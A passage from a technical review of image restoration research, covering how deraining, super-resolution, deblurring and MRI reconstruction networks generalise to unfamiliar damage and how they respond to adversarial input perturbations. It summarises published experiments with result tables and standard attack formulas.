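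As a compromise, Hu and colleagues recommend widening the range of training rain and using a moderate number of backgrounds. With 256 backgrounds and wide-range rain, RCDNet beat the conventional version on both rain removal and PSNR. But the tipping point depends on the type of picture and the variety of the rain, so an engineer has to test on unfamiliar rain to find it. Hu and colleagues concede that controlling the ratio by hand is hard in practice.

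Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to have the network learn image content before it learns to remove damage. They start from VQGAN, a generative model trained on the ImageNet photographs. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, the model replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook, and a decoder draws the image from those entries. Hu and colleagues freeze the codebook and the decoder and train only the encoder, on 10,000 pairs of damaged and clean images. The decoder therefore has to build the output from pieces learned from clean photographs, whatever vectors the encoder produces for a streak.

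They compared the codebook model with three networks trained from scratch on 30,000 images, testing all of them on damage absent from training. After training on Gaussian noise, the three networks left heavy artefacts in 300 pictures with black and white specks on 2% of the pixels, even though a median filter, one of the oldest untrained methods, handles such specks well. After training on blur that was equal in all directions, they left ringing around edges in pictures with motion blur. The codebook model did visibly better on specks, motion blur and unseen rain. On motion blur it reached a PSNR of 29.5 dB, about 1 dB more than the others. PSNR is more informative for motion blur because blur affects every pixel, so a model can't score well by preserving an untouched background.

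For rain and specks, the ordinary networks often scored better on the usual quality measures. Hu and colleagues then used DepictQA, a model that compares two images in words, and it rated the codebook output better more than 90% of the time. However, several of them had helped to build DepictQA, and they had tuned it to judge only whether the artefacts were gone. It therefore does not mark down a restored picture for containing the wrong details, which is the obvious risk of drawing every output from a fixed stock of parts. They acknowledge that the output can shift position slightly, that the method needs a lot of computation, and that it depends on how well the pretrained model covers the subject matter. A codebook learned from everyday photographs may work badly on medical scans.

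Hu and colleagues also trained a network of the same general structure from scratch, without the codebook step, and like the others it failed on unseen rain. They take this as proof that the codebook accounts for their method's success. But this network lacked both the codebook and the pretraining on ImageNet, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

### Upscaling with the wrong blur or noise

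Rain is an easy case to analyse because the damage lies on top of the picture. In super-resolution the damage runs through the whole image, and the standard test is to vary the blur or noise applied before or after the picture is shrunk. Liu and colleagues did this for fourfold enlargement, with 800 small patches at each setting. They trained several copies of SRResNet, each on different damage. SRResNet is the squared-error network that Ledig and colleagues built alongside SRGAN. The table gives PSNR in decibels. Blur is given as the width of the blurring kernel, and noise as a standard deviation in brightness levels.

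| Training damage | Shrinking only | Blur 2 | Blur 4 | Noise 20 | Noise 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking only | 25.87 | 22.69 | 20.19 | 17.95 | 12.42 |
| Blur 2 | 16.20 | 25.80 | 20.69 | – | – |
| Blur 0 to 4 | 25.48 | 25.37 | 22.49 | – | – |
| Noise 0 to 20 | 25.59 | – | – | 23.11 | 14.27 |
| Blur 0 to 4 and noise 0 to 20 | 25.10 | 24.87 | 22.50 | 22.94 | 18.56 |

The network trained on shrinking alone loses 3.18 dB when the pictures are also blurred by 2. This could be because blurred pictures are harder to restore or because they are unfamiliar to the network. In the second row, a network of the same design trained on blur 2 scores 25.80 dB on the blurred pictures, 0.07 dB less than the first network scores on unblurred ones. The harder task therefore accounts for 0.07 dB of the loss, and the distribution-shift gap for the other 3.11 dB.

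A network can also fail on pictures that are less damaged than those it was trained on. The network trained on blur 2 scores only 16.20 dB on pictures without blur. This is 9.67 dB below the network trained on pictures without blur, or about nine times the squared error. Presumably, the blur 2 network sharpens every picture by the amount that blur 2 requires. Assuming too much blur may therefore do more harm than assuming none.

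Scores fall more gradually at first when noise exceeds the training range. The network trained on noise up to level 20 scores 22.47 dB at level 25, but only 16.70 dB at level 40 and 14.27 dB at level 50. Liu and colleagues did not train a network on level 50 alone, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much of this fall comes from the harder task. The network in the last row of the table also trained on no noise above level 20, but its training included varied blur, and it scores 18.56 dB at level 50. At least 4.29 dB of the other network's loss was therefore avoidable.

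This fits the rain experiments, where more varied damage in training also delayed the breakdown. But the comparison covers only two networks, and Liu and colleagues did not set out to test the idea.

### Training on wide mixtures of damage

BSRGAN and Real-ESRGAN are trained on much more varied damage. Each training image goes through a random sequence of blurring, resizing, added noise and JPEG compression. BSRGAN shuffles the order of these steps, and Real-ESRGAN applies the sequence more than once.

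How much image quality a network loses by training on a mixture of damage, rather than on a single kind, depends on the damage. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Blind Super-Resolution*, measured this loss by training the same network design once on a mixture and once on each of eight kinds of damage. Their mixture was lighter than those of the two published models, with random amounts of blur, noise and compression in every training image. They also tried a "gated" version, which includes each of the three with a probability of one half. These are some of the results on 100 photographs, in decibels.

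| Damage besides shrinking | Bicubic interpolation | All three in every image | Gated mixture | Matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.63 | 25.62 | 26.25 | 26.36 |
| Blur | 25.40 | 26.76 | 27.31 | 27.68 |
| Noise | 21.56 | 24.58 | 25.31 | 25.46 |
| Blur and noise | 21.90 | 24.33 | 24.95 | 25.34 |
| Blur, noise and compression | 21.72 | 24.11 | 24.07 | 24.15 |

The last column of the table shows the difficulty of each task, with scores ranging over 3.5 dB. Comparing the two mixture columns with the last one shows how much training on a mixture lowers the score, which is never much more than 1 dB. The ordinary mixture loses 0.04 dB on the full combination of damage, which resembles every training image, and 0.74 dB on pictures that were only shrunk. Its training images can have very little blur, noise or compression, but hardly ever very little of all three together, so nearly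 clean pictures are the unfamiliar ones. The gated mixture recovers most of this loss but gives up 0.04 dB on the worst pictures.

Within the range of the mixture, most of the variation in scores comes from the task itself, while in the experiment with blur 2, nearly all of it came from unfamiliarity. These findings are compatible, and together they are a good reason to use wide mixtures.

In *Crafting Training Degradation Distribution for the Accuracy-Generalization Trade-off in Real-World Super-Resolution*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared networks trained on wide and narrow ranges of damage. On mildly damaged pictures, an SRResNet trained on a very wide mixture scored 28.14 dB, against 28.86 dB for one trained on matching damage. On badly damaged pictures, the scores were 25.34 and 25.59 dB, so the wide mixture lowered the score by less than 1 dB in both tests. RCAN, a well-regarded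 network trained only on shrunken pictures, scored 23.65 dB on the mildly damaged pictures. On the badly damaged ones it scored 16.54 dB, about 9 dB below both SRResNets.

The lost detail is easier to see than to measure. Because these networks train on so much noise, they tend to remove fine texture that resembles it. Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that the pixel-accuracy versions of BSRGAN and Real-ESRGAN wiped out a large area of dense texture in a phone photograph. In a frame from the film *My Fair Lady*, the BSRGAN version turned a circular pattern into lines. Both models may also sharpen backgrounds that a photographer blurred deliberately. A network cannot determine from the picture alone whether a blur was intended, so any method that removes blur without being given its location will make some of these errors.

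Zhang, Gu and colleagues propose narrowing the mixture to suit the job. For one camera or one old film, they collect about 100 degraded pictures, without needing clean originals. They divide damage into 75 combinations of blur, noise and compression, measure which combinations produce pictures with similar statistics, and train mostly on those. On mild damage, this brought SRResNet to 28.83 dB, almost the matched score. But all the artificial test damage lay within the 75 combinations, so the experiment does not cover kinds of damage absent from the mixture.

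Zhang, Shi and colleagues ran a small test of that case. Their training mixture contained only simple Gaussian noise, and they tested the network on coloured noise and on Poisson noise, which comes from counting light particles. Training on a wider mixture that included both types raised the scores on them by 0.59 and 0.77 dB, and lowered five of the eight original scores by at most 0.14 dB. A new kind of noise at a familiar strength was therefore a far smaller problem than familiar noise at more than twice the trained strength.

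Most of these comparisons come from people with a method to promote, whether a gated mixture, a narrowed one or a frozen codebook. They are also not independent of each other, since Chao Dong, a specialist in super-resolution, co-authored all five studies of rain, noise and blur described here. For wide mixtures, this bias probably exaggerates the loss. Both teams had reason to make the standard mixture look bad, and they still found a loss of about 1 dB or less.

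### Measuring generalisation without the original

All these scores need a clean original for comparison, which real damaged photographs seldom have. Liu and colleagues proposed an index, SRGA, that needs no original and is calculated from the model's internal values instead of its output.

To compute it, they feed a set of pictures with one kind of damage through the model and record the values in the last layer before the output. They compress these to 300 numbers per picture, pool the numbers for the whole set, and fit a bell-shaped curve whose width and peakedness can vary. They do the same for a reference set that the model handles well. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Then

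SRGA = log₁₀(D + 10⁻⁵) + 5

so the index is 0 when the curves coincide, and above that each further point means roughly ten times the divergence. Liu and colleagues count values up to 2 as good generalisation and values above 3 as poor. At blur 2, the network trained on shrinking alone scores 3.33 and the one trained on blur from 0 to 4 scores 1.57. The second network's score climbs to 4.11 at blur 8, far outside its training range. In these cases the index agrees well with PSNR, and shifting the brightness of the test pictures a little hardly affects it.

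However, the index measures whether a model processes two sets of pictures alike, not whether it restores them correctly. A model that ignored its input and always returned the same picture would have a perfect score. Something similar happens with the version of SwinIR trained for realism. Between noise levels 25 and 50, its index improves from 2.53 to 1.68, while its PSNR falls from 19.5 to 17.4 dB. Liu and colleagues explain that the model seems to treat heavy noise as a kind of texture and generates sharp detail to match, which looks realistic but doesn't agree with the original. They present this as a discovery that PSNR would have missed, but it is also a clear case of hallucination, which the index scores as an improvement. They recommend using SRGA together with ordinary quality scores, and this example supports that recommendation.

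On damaged photographs from the Internet, all 13 models in the comparison have an index above 3.6, well into the poor range. Real-ESRGAN scores 3.823 and the SRResNet trained only on shrunken pictures scores 3.825, although Real-ESRGAN's results look better in the example pictures. The photographs have no clean originals, so PSNR can't be used to check whether the index or the visual impression is right.

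## Experiments with inputs altered to spoil the output

An adversarial perturbation can ruin a restored image while remaining almost invisible in the input, unlike unfamiliar rain or blur. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made an early systematic study of such perturbations in super-resolution, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked eight published networks for fourfold enlargement, plus bicubic interpolation for comparison, on the standard test sets Set5, Set14 and BSD100, which contain 5, 14 and 100 photographs.

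### The attack and its main result

An attacker rarely has the true high-resolution image, so the attack uses the model's normal output as its reference point. With y₀ as the original small image, the attacker looks for the altered image y within the attack budget ε that maximises

L(y) = ‖f(y) − f(y₀)‖

The search starts at y₀ and repeats this step T = 50 times:

yₙ₊₁ = clip( yₙ + (ε/T) · sign ∇L(yₙ) )

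The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇L at each pixel, brighter or darker, so all pixels move by the same amount. The clip function pulls back any pixel that has left the attack budget or the valid brightness range. With a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels, one step moves a pixel by 0.16 levels, and a pixel reaches the 8-level limit only if all fifty steps move it in the same direction.

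For EDSR, a large network trained for pixel accuracy, the altered Set5 inputs had a PSNR of 41.37 dB relative to the originals, but the resulting outputs had a PSNR of only 17.05 dB relative to the normal outputs. The mean squared error was about 270 times as large in the output as in the input. A typical pixel changed by about 2 brightness levels in the input and about 36 in the output. Because the output also has sixteen times as many pixels, the output vector moved roughly 66 times as far as the input vector, so EDSR's Lipschitz constant is at least about 66.

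The altered inputs looked the same as the originals, but most of the networks covered the enlarged picture with fingerprint-like patterns. Choi and colleagues attacked bicubic interpolation in the same way, and it was the only method whose output did not change more than its input. Missing information therefore doesn't explain the damage, since bicubic interpolation, which involves no training, could still produce a reasonable enlargement from an altered input.

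These scores compare a model's output with its own normal output rather than the true scene, so bicubic interpolation can score well even though its pictures are blurry. The choice of reference matters little when the damage is large. On BSD100, EDSR's spoiled outputs were typically 40 levels from its normal ones. If the normal outputs were 11 levels from the truth, as SRResNet's were on the same photographs in the test by Ledig and colleagues, the spoiled outputs were between about 29 and 50 levels from the truth, a PSNR of 14 to 19 dB.

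### Training objective and model size

The next table gives the BSD100 results for a budget of 8 levels, in decibels relative to each model's normal output. The last two columns give the results when Choi and colleagues computed the perturbation on one network and fed the altered image to another.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Layers | GAN training | Attack computed on the model itself | Attack computed on CARN | Attack computed on RCAN |
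|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes | 9.57 | 15.24 | 18.94 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no | 14.59 | 22.15 | 29.74 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes | 15.02 | 21.45 | 26.60 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no | 15.89 | 23.83 | – |
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no | 16.14 | 24.12 | 30.57 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no | 19.19 | 26.05 | 35.49 |
| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no | 19.40 | – | 35.57 |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no | 26.66 | 33.51 | 40.46 |

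ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but ESRGAN's training included a GAN loss. Under attack, its squared error was about three times RRDB's. Choi and colleagues explain that GAN training favours sharp texture, so the network also turns slight variations in the input into texture. The theorem of Ohayon and colleagues on realistic deterministic models is consistent with this explanation. ESRGAN's output changed by about 85 levels per pixel, a third of the brightness range, and the example pictures are degraded all over, so the attack did more than switch the output between plausible textures.

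However, ESRGAN and RRDB are only one matched pair. Choi and colleagues also write that both GAN-trained networks did worse than all the others, but in this table 4PP-EUSR, one of those two, did slightly better than RRDB.

Larger networks tended to be more vulnerable. EDSR-baseline, a smaller version of EDSR, had half EDSR's squared error under attack. Choi and colleagues attribute the trend to convolution, in which each layer mixes a pixel with its neighbours and so spreads a perturbation further. But EDSR is not the most vulnerable network, although it has by far the most parameters, and CARN-M is much more robust than CARN despite having more layers. Most of these networks also differ in other ways, so the effect of size cannot be isolated from this comparison.

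Choi and colleagues also estimated vulnerability without running the attack. They added 1,024 different random perturbations, each of at most one level per pixel, to each photograph, calculated how steeply L rose at each resulting point, and kept the largest value. This value closely tracked the attack results across networks and across photographs restored by the same network. So the steep slopes that an attacker exploits also exist at random points near ordinary photographs.

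Training on more realistic image pairs does not remove the weakness. *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports tests of EDSR, RRDB, RCAN, CARN and three other networks trained on RealSR, a dataset of real camera photographs rather than artificially shrunken ones. A ten-step attack with a budget of 8 levels still usually produced strong, structured artefacts.

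### One perturbation for many images or models

The basic attack needs a new calculation for each photograph. Choi and colleagues also searched for a single perturbation that did the most damage on average across all the BSD100 images, which they cropped to a common size. It was slightly less powerful than a separate perturbation for each image, but with a budget of only 4 levels it still caused conspicuous artefacts in RCAN's output. The same perturbation also spoiled enlargements of photographs from Set14, which had not been used in the search. An attacker could therefore prepare a perturbation before seeing the picture it will spoil.

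Choi and colleagues also tested an attack that altered only the central quarter of the picture, and measured the damage everywhere else. The damage was much smaller than in the basic attack, but the networks ranked in the same order. ESRGAN's output in the unaltered region was below 30 dB at every budget on all three image sets, except at the smallest budget on Set5. Damage outside the altered region supports their explanation that convolutional layers carry the perturbation outwards.

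All of these attacks require full access to the network's parameters. That is realistic for the eight networks, which anyone can download, but less so for software inside a camera or on a company's server. An attacker without access could compute the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the target. The table shows that success depends heavily on which two models are involved. Perturbations computed on CARN clearly degraded the output of most of the other networks, while those computed on RCAN hardly affected CARN or CARN-M.

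Perturbations designed for CARN degraded ESRGAN's output about as much as perturbations designed for RRDB degraded RRDB's. ESRGAN and CARN may share a weakness, or ESRGAN may amplify almost any disturbance. Testing ESRGAN with random noise of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

Denoising networks seem to have more weaknesses in common. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes an attack that leaves the statistics of the noise almost unchanged, so the altered picture still looks like an ordinary noisy one. Nearly the same altered images spoiled the output of every kind of denoising network tested, including blind networks, networks given the noise level, and hybrids of networks and hand-written algorithms. BM3D, an untrained method that groups similar patches and filters them together, resisted the attack.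 But an attack that follows a network's gradients is harder to apply to such an algorithm, so the choice of attack may partly explain BM3D's resistance.

*A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (2024) applied the same attack to networks that remove speckle, the grainy noise in radar images. The altered images came from a ten-layer network called SAR-CNN. Given these images, a second network, AGSDNet, produced the same kind of fine ripples as SAR-CNN, and a third, TB-SAR, blurred the edges of objects.

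### Steering the output towards another picture

An attacker can also choose what the restored picture should show. The method is almost the same, except that each step reduces the distance between the output and a target image. Choi and colleagues took two adjacent frames of a video, one with the man's eyes open and one with them half closed, and altered the small open-eyed image by up to 16 levels. Ten of 20 observers judged the eyes in the enlargement closed. With the same limit, Choi and colleagues made ESRGAN turn the number 87 on a score card into 89, and all 20 observers read it as 89. An attacker could target a recognition program in the same way, but both tests used human observers.

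In both cases the target was very close to the original. Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, tried much more distant targets. They attacked two blind networks, MPRNet and DeblurGANv2, and two non-blind ones that receive the exact blur as an extra input. With changes of at most 4 levels, they made the blind networks turn a woman into a baby and an elephant into a tiger. The table gives their results for blurred faces under this limit, as PSNR in decibels. They calculated PSNR against the true image, unlike Choi and colleagues.

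| Network | Unaltered input, compared with the truth | Attack to cause any damage, compared with the truth | Attack towards a target, compared with the truth | Attack towards a target, compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet (blind) | 26.81 | 11.29 | 9.77 | 26.80 |
| DeblurGANv2 (blind) | 27.13 | 5.65 | 10.26 | 20.57 |
| Deep Wiener network (non-blind) | 22.91 | 11.65 | 19.28 | 11.31 |
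| Learned gradient descent (non-blind) | 26.98 | 24.13 | 24.55 | 10.19 |

Under attack, MPRNet reproduced the attacker's picture as accurately as it normally reproduces the real scene. DeblurGANv2 fell to 5.65 dB in the untargeted attack. This is worse than a plain mid-grey rectangle, which always scores at least 6.02 dB because no pixel can differ from mid-grey by more than half the brightness range.

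Ambiguity in the measurement can't explain why the network produced the baby. The altered input is almost identical to the blurred picture of the woman, which looks very different from a blurred picture of the baby, so it still contains enough information to rule out the network's output.

When an attack targets a small detail, the restoration problem itself contributes more to the attack's success. Gandikota and colleagues altered the input so that the networks would restore a road sign with a different speed limit. The blind networks turned a 30 into a 90 at a budget of 4 levels, while the deep Wiener network needed 12 for a clear success, and learned gradient descent barely changed the number even at 12. When they narrowed the blur from 25 to 17 to 11 pixels, the deep Wiener network became harder to fool. This makes sense because a wide blur makes the two numbers look more alike in the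 input, so a smaller change can turn one into the other.

The non-blind networks were harder to steer, but the reason is uncertain. Gandikota and colleagues note that blind deblurring is a less well-determined problem and that only the non-blind networks had trained on noisy inputs. They cite *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020), in which training with noise made CT networks more robust, and standard networks resisted attack in several reconstruction tasks, including MRI. Despite both advantages, the deep Wiener network did about as badly as MPRNet under the untargeted attack.

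The results for learned gradient descent may also overstate its robustness. This network refines its estimate in repeated rounds, and computing gradients through many rounds takes a lot of computing resources. Gandikota and colleagues therefore computed the perturbations on a version with 10 rounds and tested them on one with 50, so the attack was not tailored to the model they tested. Their test set comes from only ten sharp photographs, each blurred in eight ways.

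### Newer network designs and stronger attacks

Research on image classifiers had suggested that transformers, which can combine information from across an image, resist attacks better than older designs. Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023) tested this for deblurring in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*. They attacked Restormer, a restoration transformer, and two simplified networks derived from it, Baseline and NAFNet. The test set was 1,111 photographs with realistic motion blur, and the attack budget was about 8 levels. The table gives PSNR relative to the true image.

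| Network | Unaltered input | After 5 attack steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 31.99 | 11.36 | 9.05 | 7.59 |
| Baseline | 32.48 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 |
| NAFNet | 32.87 | 8.67 | 6.68 | 5.81 |

Restormer's transformer architecture gave no useful protection against the attack. NAFNet was the most accurate network on unaltered pictures but the least accurate under attack. After 20 attack steps, it also scored below a grey rectangle. Restormer and Baseline produced ringing around edges, while NAFNet added grid patterns and mixed up colours.

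A model that holds up under a weak attack can still fail under a stronger one. Agnihotri and colleagues also attacked an intermediate design between Baseline and NAFNet, using a budget of only 2 levels. After one attack step it scored 25.14 dB, higher than either Baseline or NAFNet. After three steps it scored 10.37 dB, compared with 17.19 for Baseline and 18.80 for NAFNet. Replacing its smooth activation function, which transforms the values passing between layers, with a simpler one called ReLU raised the three-step score to 20.96 dB, so a small design choice can greatly affect robustness. However, the ReLU version produced blurry images.

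*Beware of Aliases* (2024) reports a similar trade-off between accuracy and stability. A variant of Restormer that shrinks image data differently inside the network scored 14.66 dB after 20 attack steps, about 7 dB more than the original. On unaltered pictures it scored 23.85 dB, about 8 dB less than the original. Gottschling and colleagues found the same pattern in their three networks trained with different amounts of noise.

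### One altered image for every enlargement

Newer upscaling models can enlarge a picture by any factor. LIIF, for example, turns the small image into a function that returns a colour for any position. Attacking the full output takes a lot of computation, because a thirtyfold enlargement has 900 output pixels for each input pixel. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead maximise the change in colour at just four random positions for each input pixel.

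One altered image spoils every enlargement. For LIIF on BSD100, the altered inputs stayed at 38.36 dB relative to the originals, while the outputs fell to 17.85 dB for twofold enlargement, 16.62 dB for fourfold and 17.75 dB for thirtyfold. The outputs of CiaoSR, a later model of the same type, fell to between 12 and 13 dB. But the attack changed CiaoSR's inputs more, leaving them at 32.80 dB, so the lower scores don't prove that it is the weaker model.

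Huang and colleagues also tried to make their perturbations work on other models. They added a term that exaggerates colour differences between neighbouring positions, because fine detail is difficult for all upscaling models to restore. This lowered the other models' scores by only about half a decibel. For fourfold enlargement, four related models scored 23 to 27 dB on images altered to spoil LIIF's output, far better than LIIF's 16.62 dB. The models share a basic design, so the perturbations may well be less effective on an unrelated model.

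In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the attack budget over the steps. When they divided it evenly, as Choi and colleagues had, LIIF scored 22.87 dB for eightfold enlargement. When they started with large steps and made them smaller, it scored 17.07 dB, although the inputs had changed only slightly more. Choi and colleagues' 2019 figures may therefore understate how vulnerable those eight networks were.

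Huang and colleagues suggest that picture agencies and streaming services could use the method to protect their work by altering their low-resolution previews, so that anyone who tried to enlarge one would get a spoiled picture. This would depend on transfer, because the owner cannot know which model someone will use.

### Attacks through a reference image

Some upscaling models copy texture from a second input, a sharp picture of a similar scene. *RefSR-Adv* (Dai and Jiang, 2026) altered only this reference picture, by up to 8 levels per pixel, and left the small image being upscaled untouched. Checking the small image for tampering would therefore not reveal the attack. The table gives the results for fourfold upscaling on one of three datasets, as PSNR in decibels relative to the true image.

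| Model | Clean reference | Reference with random noise | Attacked reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTSR | 25.40 | 25.39 | 21.84 |
| MASA | 24.65 | 24.47 | 19.69 |
| DATSR | 27.76 | 27.62 | 17.12 |
| SSMTF | 28.13 | 27.93 | 18.88 |

In the random-noise column, which serves as a control, DATSR lost 0.14 dB. It lost 10.64 dB under attack, so the damage depends on the exact pattern of the change. A low score under attack therefore does not predict how well a model will perform on images with ordinary sensor noise.

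Dai and Jiang say TTSR and MASA do better because they shrink the reference before using it, which removes much of the fine perturbation. The small image, which the attack leaves untouched, determines the overall layout of the scene, so the attack ruins texture but does not replace one object with another.

They also trained each model with and without the GAN and perceptual loss terms that favour realistic texture. On all three datasets, TTSR, MASA and DATSR lost more PSNR under attack when trained with these terms. SSMTF lost slightly less with them than without. This strengthens the evidence from ESRGAN and RRDB that the training objective matters, although the effect was mostly smaller here and did not hold for every model.

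Their other main claim is that models become more vulnerable as the reference gets more similar to the scene. For DATSR, the attack lowered the score by 10.64 dB with the most similar references and by 8.63 dB with the least similar. But most of this difference arises because the least similar references lower the score even without an attack. The scores under attack were 17.12 and 17.56 dB, so the attacked pictures were almost equally bad.

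Dai and Jiang assume full access to the model and report that transfer between models remains difficult. They also leave out diffusion models, arguing that random denoising differs too much from how the deterministic models in their test work.

### Models that use random numbers

An attacker who wants to spoil the output of a model that draws fresh random numbers has to find a change that does harm whatever numbers come up. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) reports the attack of Choi and colleagues on SRFlow, an upscaling model of this type that produces realistic output. SRFlow was about as robust as EDSR and much more robust than ESRGAN. The paper concludes that realism makes a model fragile only if the model is deterministic, which agrees with the later theorem of Ohayon and colleagues. However, EDSR is a low standard, since its output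 fell to about 17 dB. Randomness may remove the extra weakness that comes with realism, but SRFlow remained open to attack.

*Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023) proves that models which sample from the possible images are robust around a single measurement, provided that they have learned appropriately. This condition matters because a model that has learned the right distribution for familiar inputs may not have learned it for unfamiliar ones.

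SRFlow generates images differently from a diffusion model, so these results do not establish how diffusion models behave. Attacking a diffusion model with gradients also takes a lot of computation, because the calculation has to run back through every denoising step. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) uses an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker shifts all the pixels in a random direction, runs the model, and estimates from the results which direction does more damage. The test covers 3,000 degraded faces and several types of face restoration model, including OSDFace, a single-step diffusion model, and flow-matching models, which gradually turn one image into another. This attack is closer to what an outsider who can only submit pictures could do. But the estimated directions are noisy, so a model that withstands it might still fail against an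 attack that uses exact gradients.

*Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) examines diffusion models when some measurements are badly wrong, for example because of a faulty sensor. It treats standard diffusion sampling as stable under small disturbances and adds a correction for these outliers. The correction is useful against faulty equipment, but it targets large errors in a few measurements, whereas an adversarial perturbation is tiny and spread over the whole image.

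## Trained and untrained methods compared on MRI scans

An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies line by line, which takes a long time. An accelerated scan skips most of the lines, so at fourfold acceleration a reconstruction method has to produce the whole image from about a quarter of the measurements. Hospitals commonly use sparsity-based reconstruction for this, but trained networks now produce more accurate images. Researchers have disagreed about whether the networks are also more fragile, largely because they tested attacks on different methods.

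### Three tests of six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested four MRI networks and two CT networks in three ways. In the first test, they searched for a tiny change r to an image x that makes

½‖f(A(x + r)) − f(A(x))‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

as large as possible. The first term rewards damage to the output, and the second keeps r small. In the second test, they inserted playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT" into a scan and checked whether the network reproduced them. In the third, they changed the number of measurements. The table summarises the results, with a dash where they describe none.

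| Network | Measurements in training | Tiny perturbation | Inserted symbols | More measurements than in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | severe distortion | recovered | network cannot accept them |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | severe distortion | recovered | better image |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | severe artefacts | partly degraded | no improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | badly blurred | worse image |
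| Med 50 | CT, 50 angles | clear artefacts | – | worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 angles | – | lost | much worse image |

The perturbations were almost invisible in the images. A heart symbol in AUTOMAP's output faded and then vanished as the perturbation grew. The smallest perturbation for Deep MRI produced a wrong image that a doctor could not easily dismiss as an artefact.

Antun and colleagues then gave the same altered measurements to a sparsity-based method, and its images hardly changed. The measurements still contained enough information for a good image, so the restoration problem itself does not explain the networks' failures. But this does not show that the sparsity-based method is stable, because nobody had looked for inputs that would make it fail.

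The third test resembles the super-resolution experiment in which a network trained on blurred pictures did badly on sharper ones. Med 50 and Ell 50 have the same design, but Med 50 was trained on medical scans and Ell 50 only on ellipses. Ell 50's image quality fell more steeply, so some of the loss depends on the training images. Antun and colleagues conclude that a hospital might need hundreds of networks, one for each combination of settings. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) instead proposes varying the sampling pattern during training, including changes chosen to cause the largest error.

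### An attack on the classical method

Genzel and colleagues argued that a fair test also has to attack the classical method. They chose total-variation (TV) minimisation, which looks for an image that fits the measurements and has the smallest possible sum of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. A computer finds this image by repeating a calculation many times, and they wrote out the repetitions as one long formula so that they could compute gradients and attack TV in the same way as a network. For each method, they searched for the measurement noise of length at most η that causes the largest error, and kept the worst result from several random starting points. The fixed limit η allows the same maximum noise against every method, whereas a penalty on the size of the noise controls it only indirectly.

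The next table compares TV with two networks. The U-Net cleans up a rough first reconstruction. ItNet repeats this step and, after each round, adjusts the image to fit the measurements better, a correction called data consistency. Errors are percentages of the length of the true image, and noise levels are percentages of the length of the measurements.

| Method | Ellipses, no noise | Ellipses, 8% random noise | Ellipses, 8% attack | Knee scans, no noise | Knee scans, 2.5% attack |
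|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.44 | 5.52 | 20.72 | 8.39 | 12.96 |
| U-Net | 2.94 | 3.72 | 20.41 | 8.18 | 9.84 |
| ItNet | 1.45 | 2.50 | 18.98 | 7.08 | 9.20 |

On real knee scans, the attack raised TV's error by 4.6 percentage points, the U-Net's by 1.7 and ItNet's by 2.1. On artificial ellipses, which suit TV because their brightness varies little inside each shape, all three methods did about equally badly. Random noise of the same size did far less harm to all three, so a large gap between random and worst-case noise is not unique to networks.

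Genzel and colleagues suspect that the networks in the earlier study failed because they were trained without noise. The group trained two versions of ItNet on handwritten digits, one with added noise and one without, and the second version's error rose sharply under an attack of about 15%. The lack of noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because Antun and colleagues write that AUTOMAP's training measurements included random noise, and it still failed badly.

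The choice of measurements also affects robustness. Most of the MRI tests by Genzel and colleagues used frequencies along lines radiating from the centre, about 17% of the total. When they switched to parallel lines, as in the public fastMRI competition, both TV and a trained network became more vulnerable and produced line-shaped artefacts, even though more of the frequencies were kept (about 23%). They attribute this to some image features lying closer to the null space with parallel lines, so that a small change in the measurements can produce a large change in the image. This part of the weakness comes from the restoration problem, so it affects both kinds of method.

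### Four methods, each with its own attack

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared two trained and two untrained methods at fourfold acceleration. The trained methods were a U-Net and VarNet, which includes data-consistency steps and was then the most accurate network for this task. The untrained methods were sparsity-based wavelet reconstruction and ConvDecoder, a neural network that uses no example images. ConvDecoder starts with random parameters for each scan and adjusts them until its output fits that scan, relying on its structure to favour plausible images.

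They attacked each method separately on ten knee images from the fastMRI dataset. The perturbation could be up to 8% of the length of the measurements. For the U-Net and VarNet they followed the gradient, as in other attacks. For the wavelet method, they searched for the perturbation z and the spoiled image x at the same time, by minimising

½‖A(x) − A(x*) − z‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁ − β‖x − x*‖²

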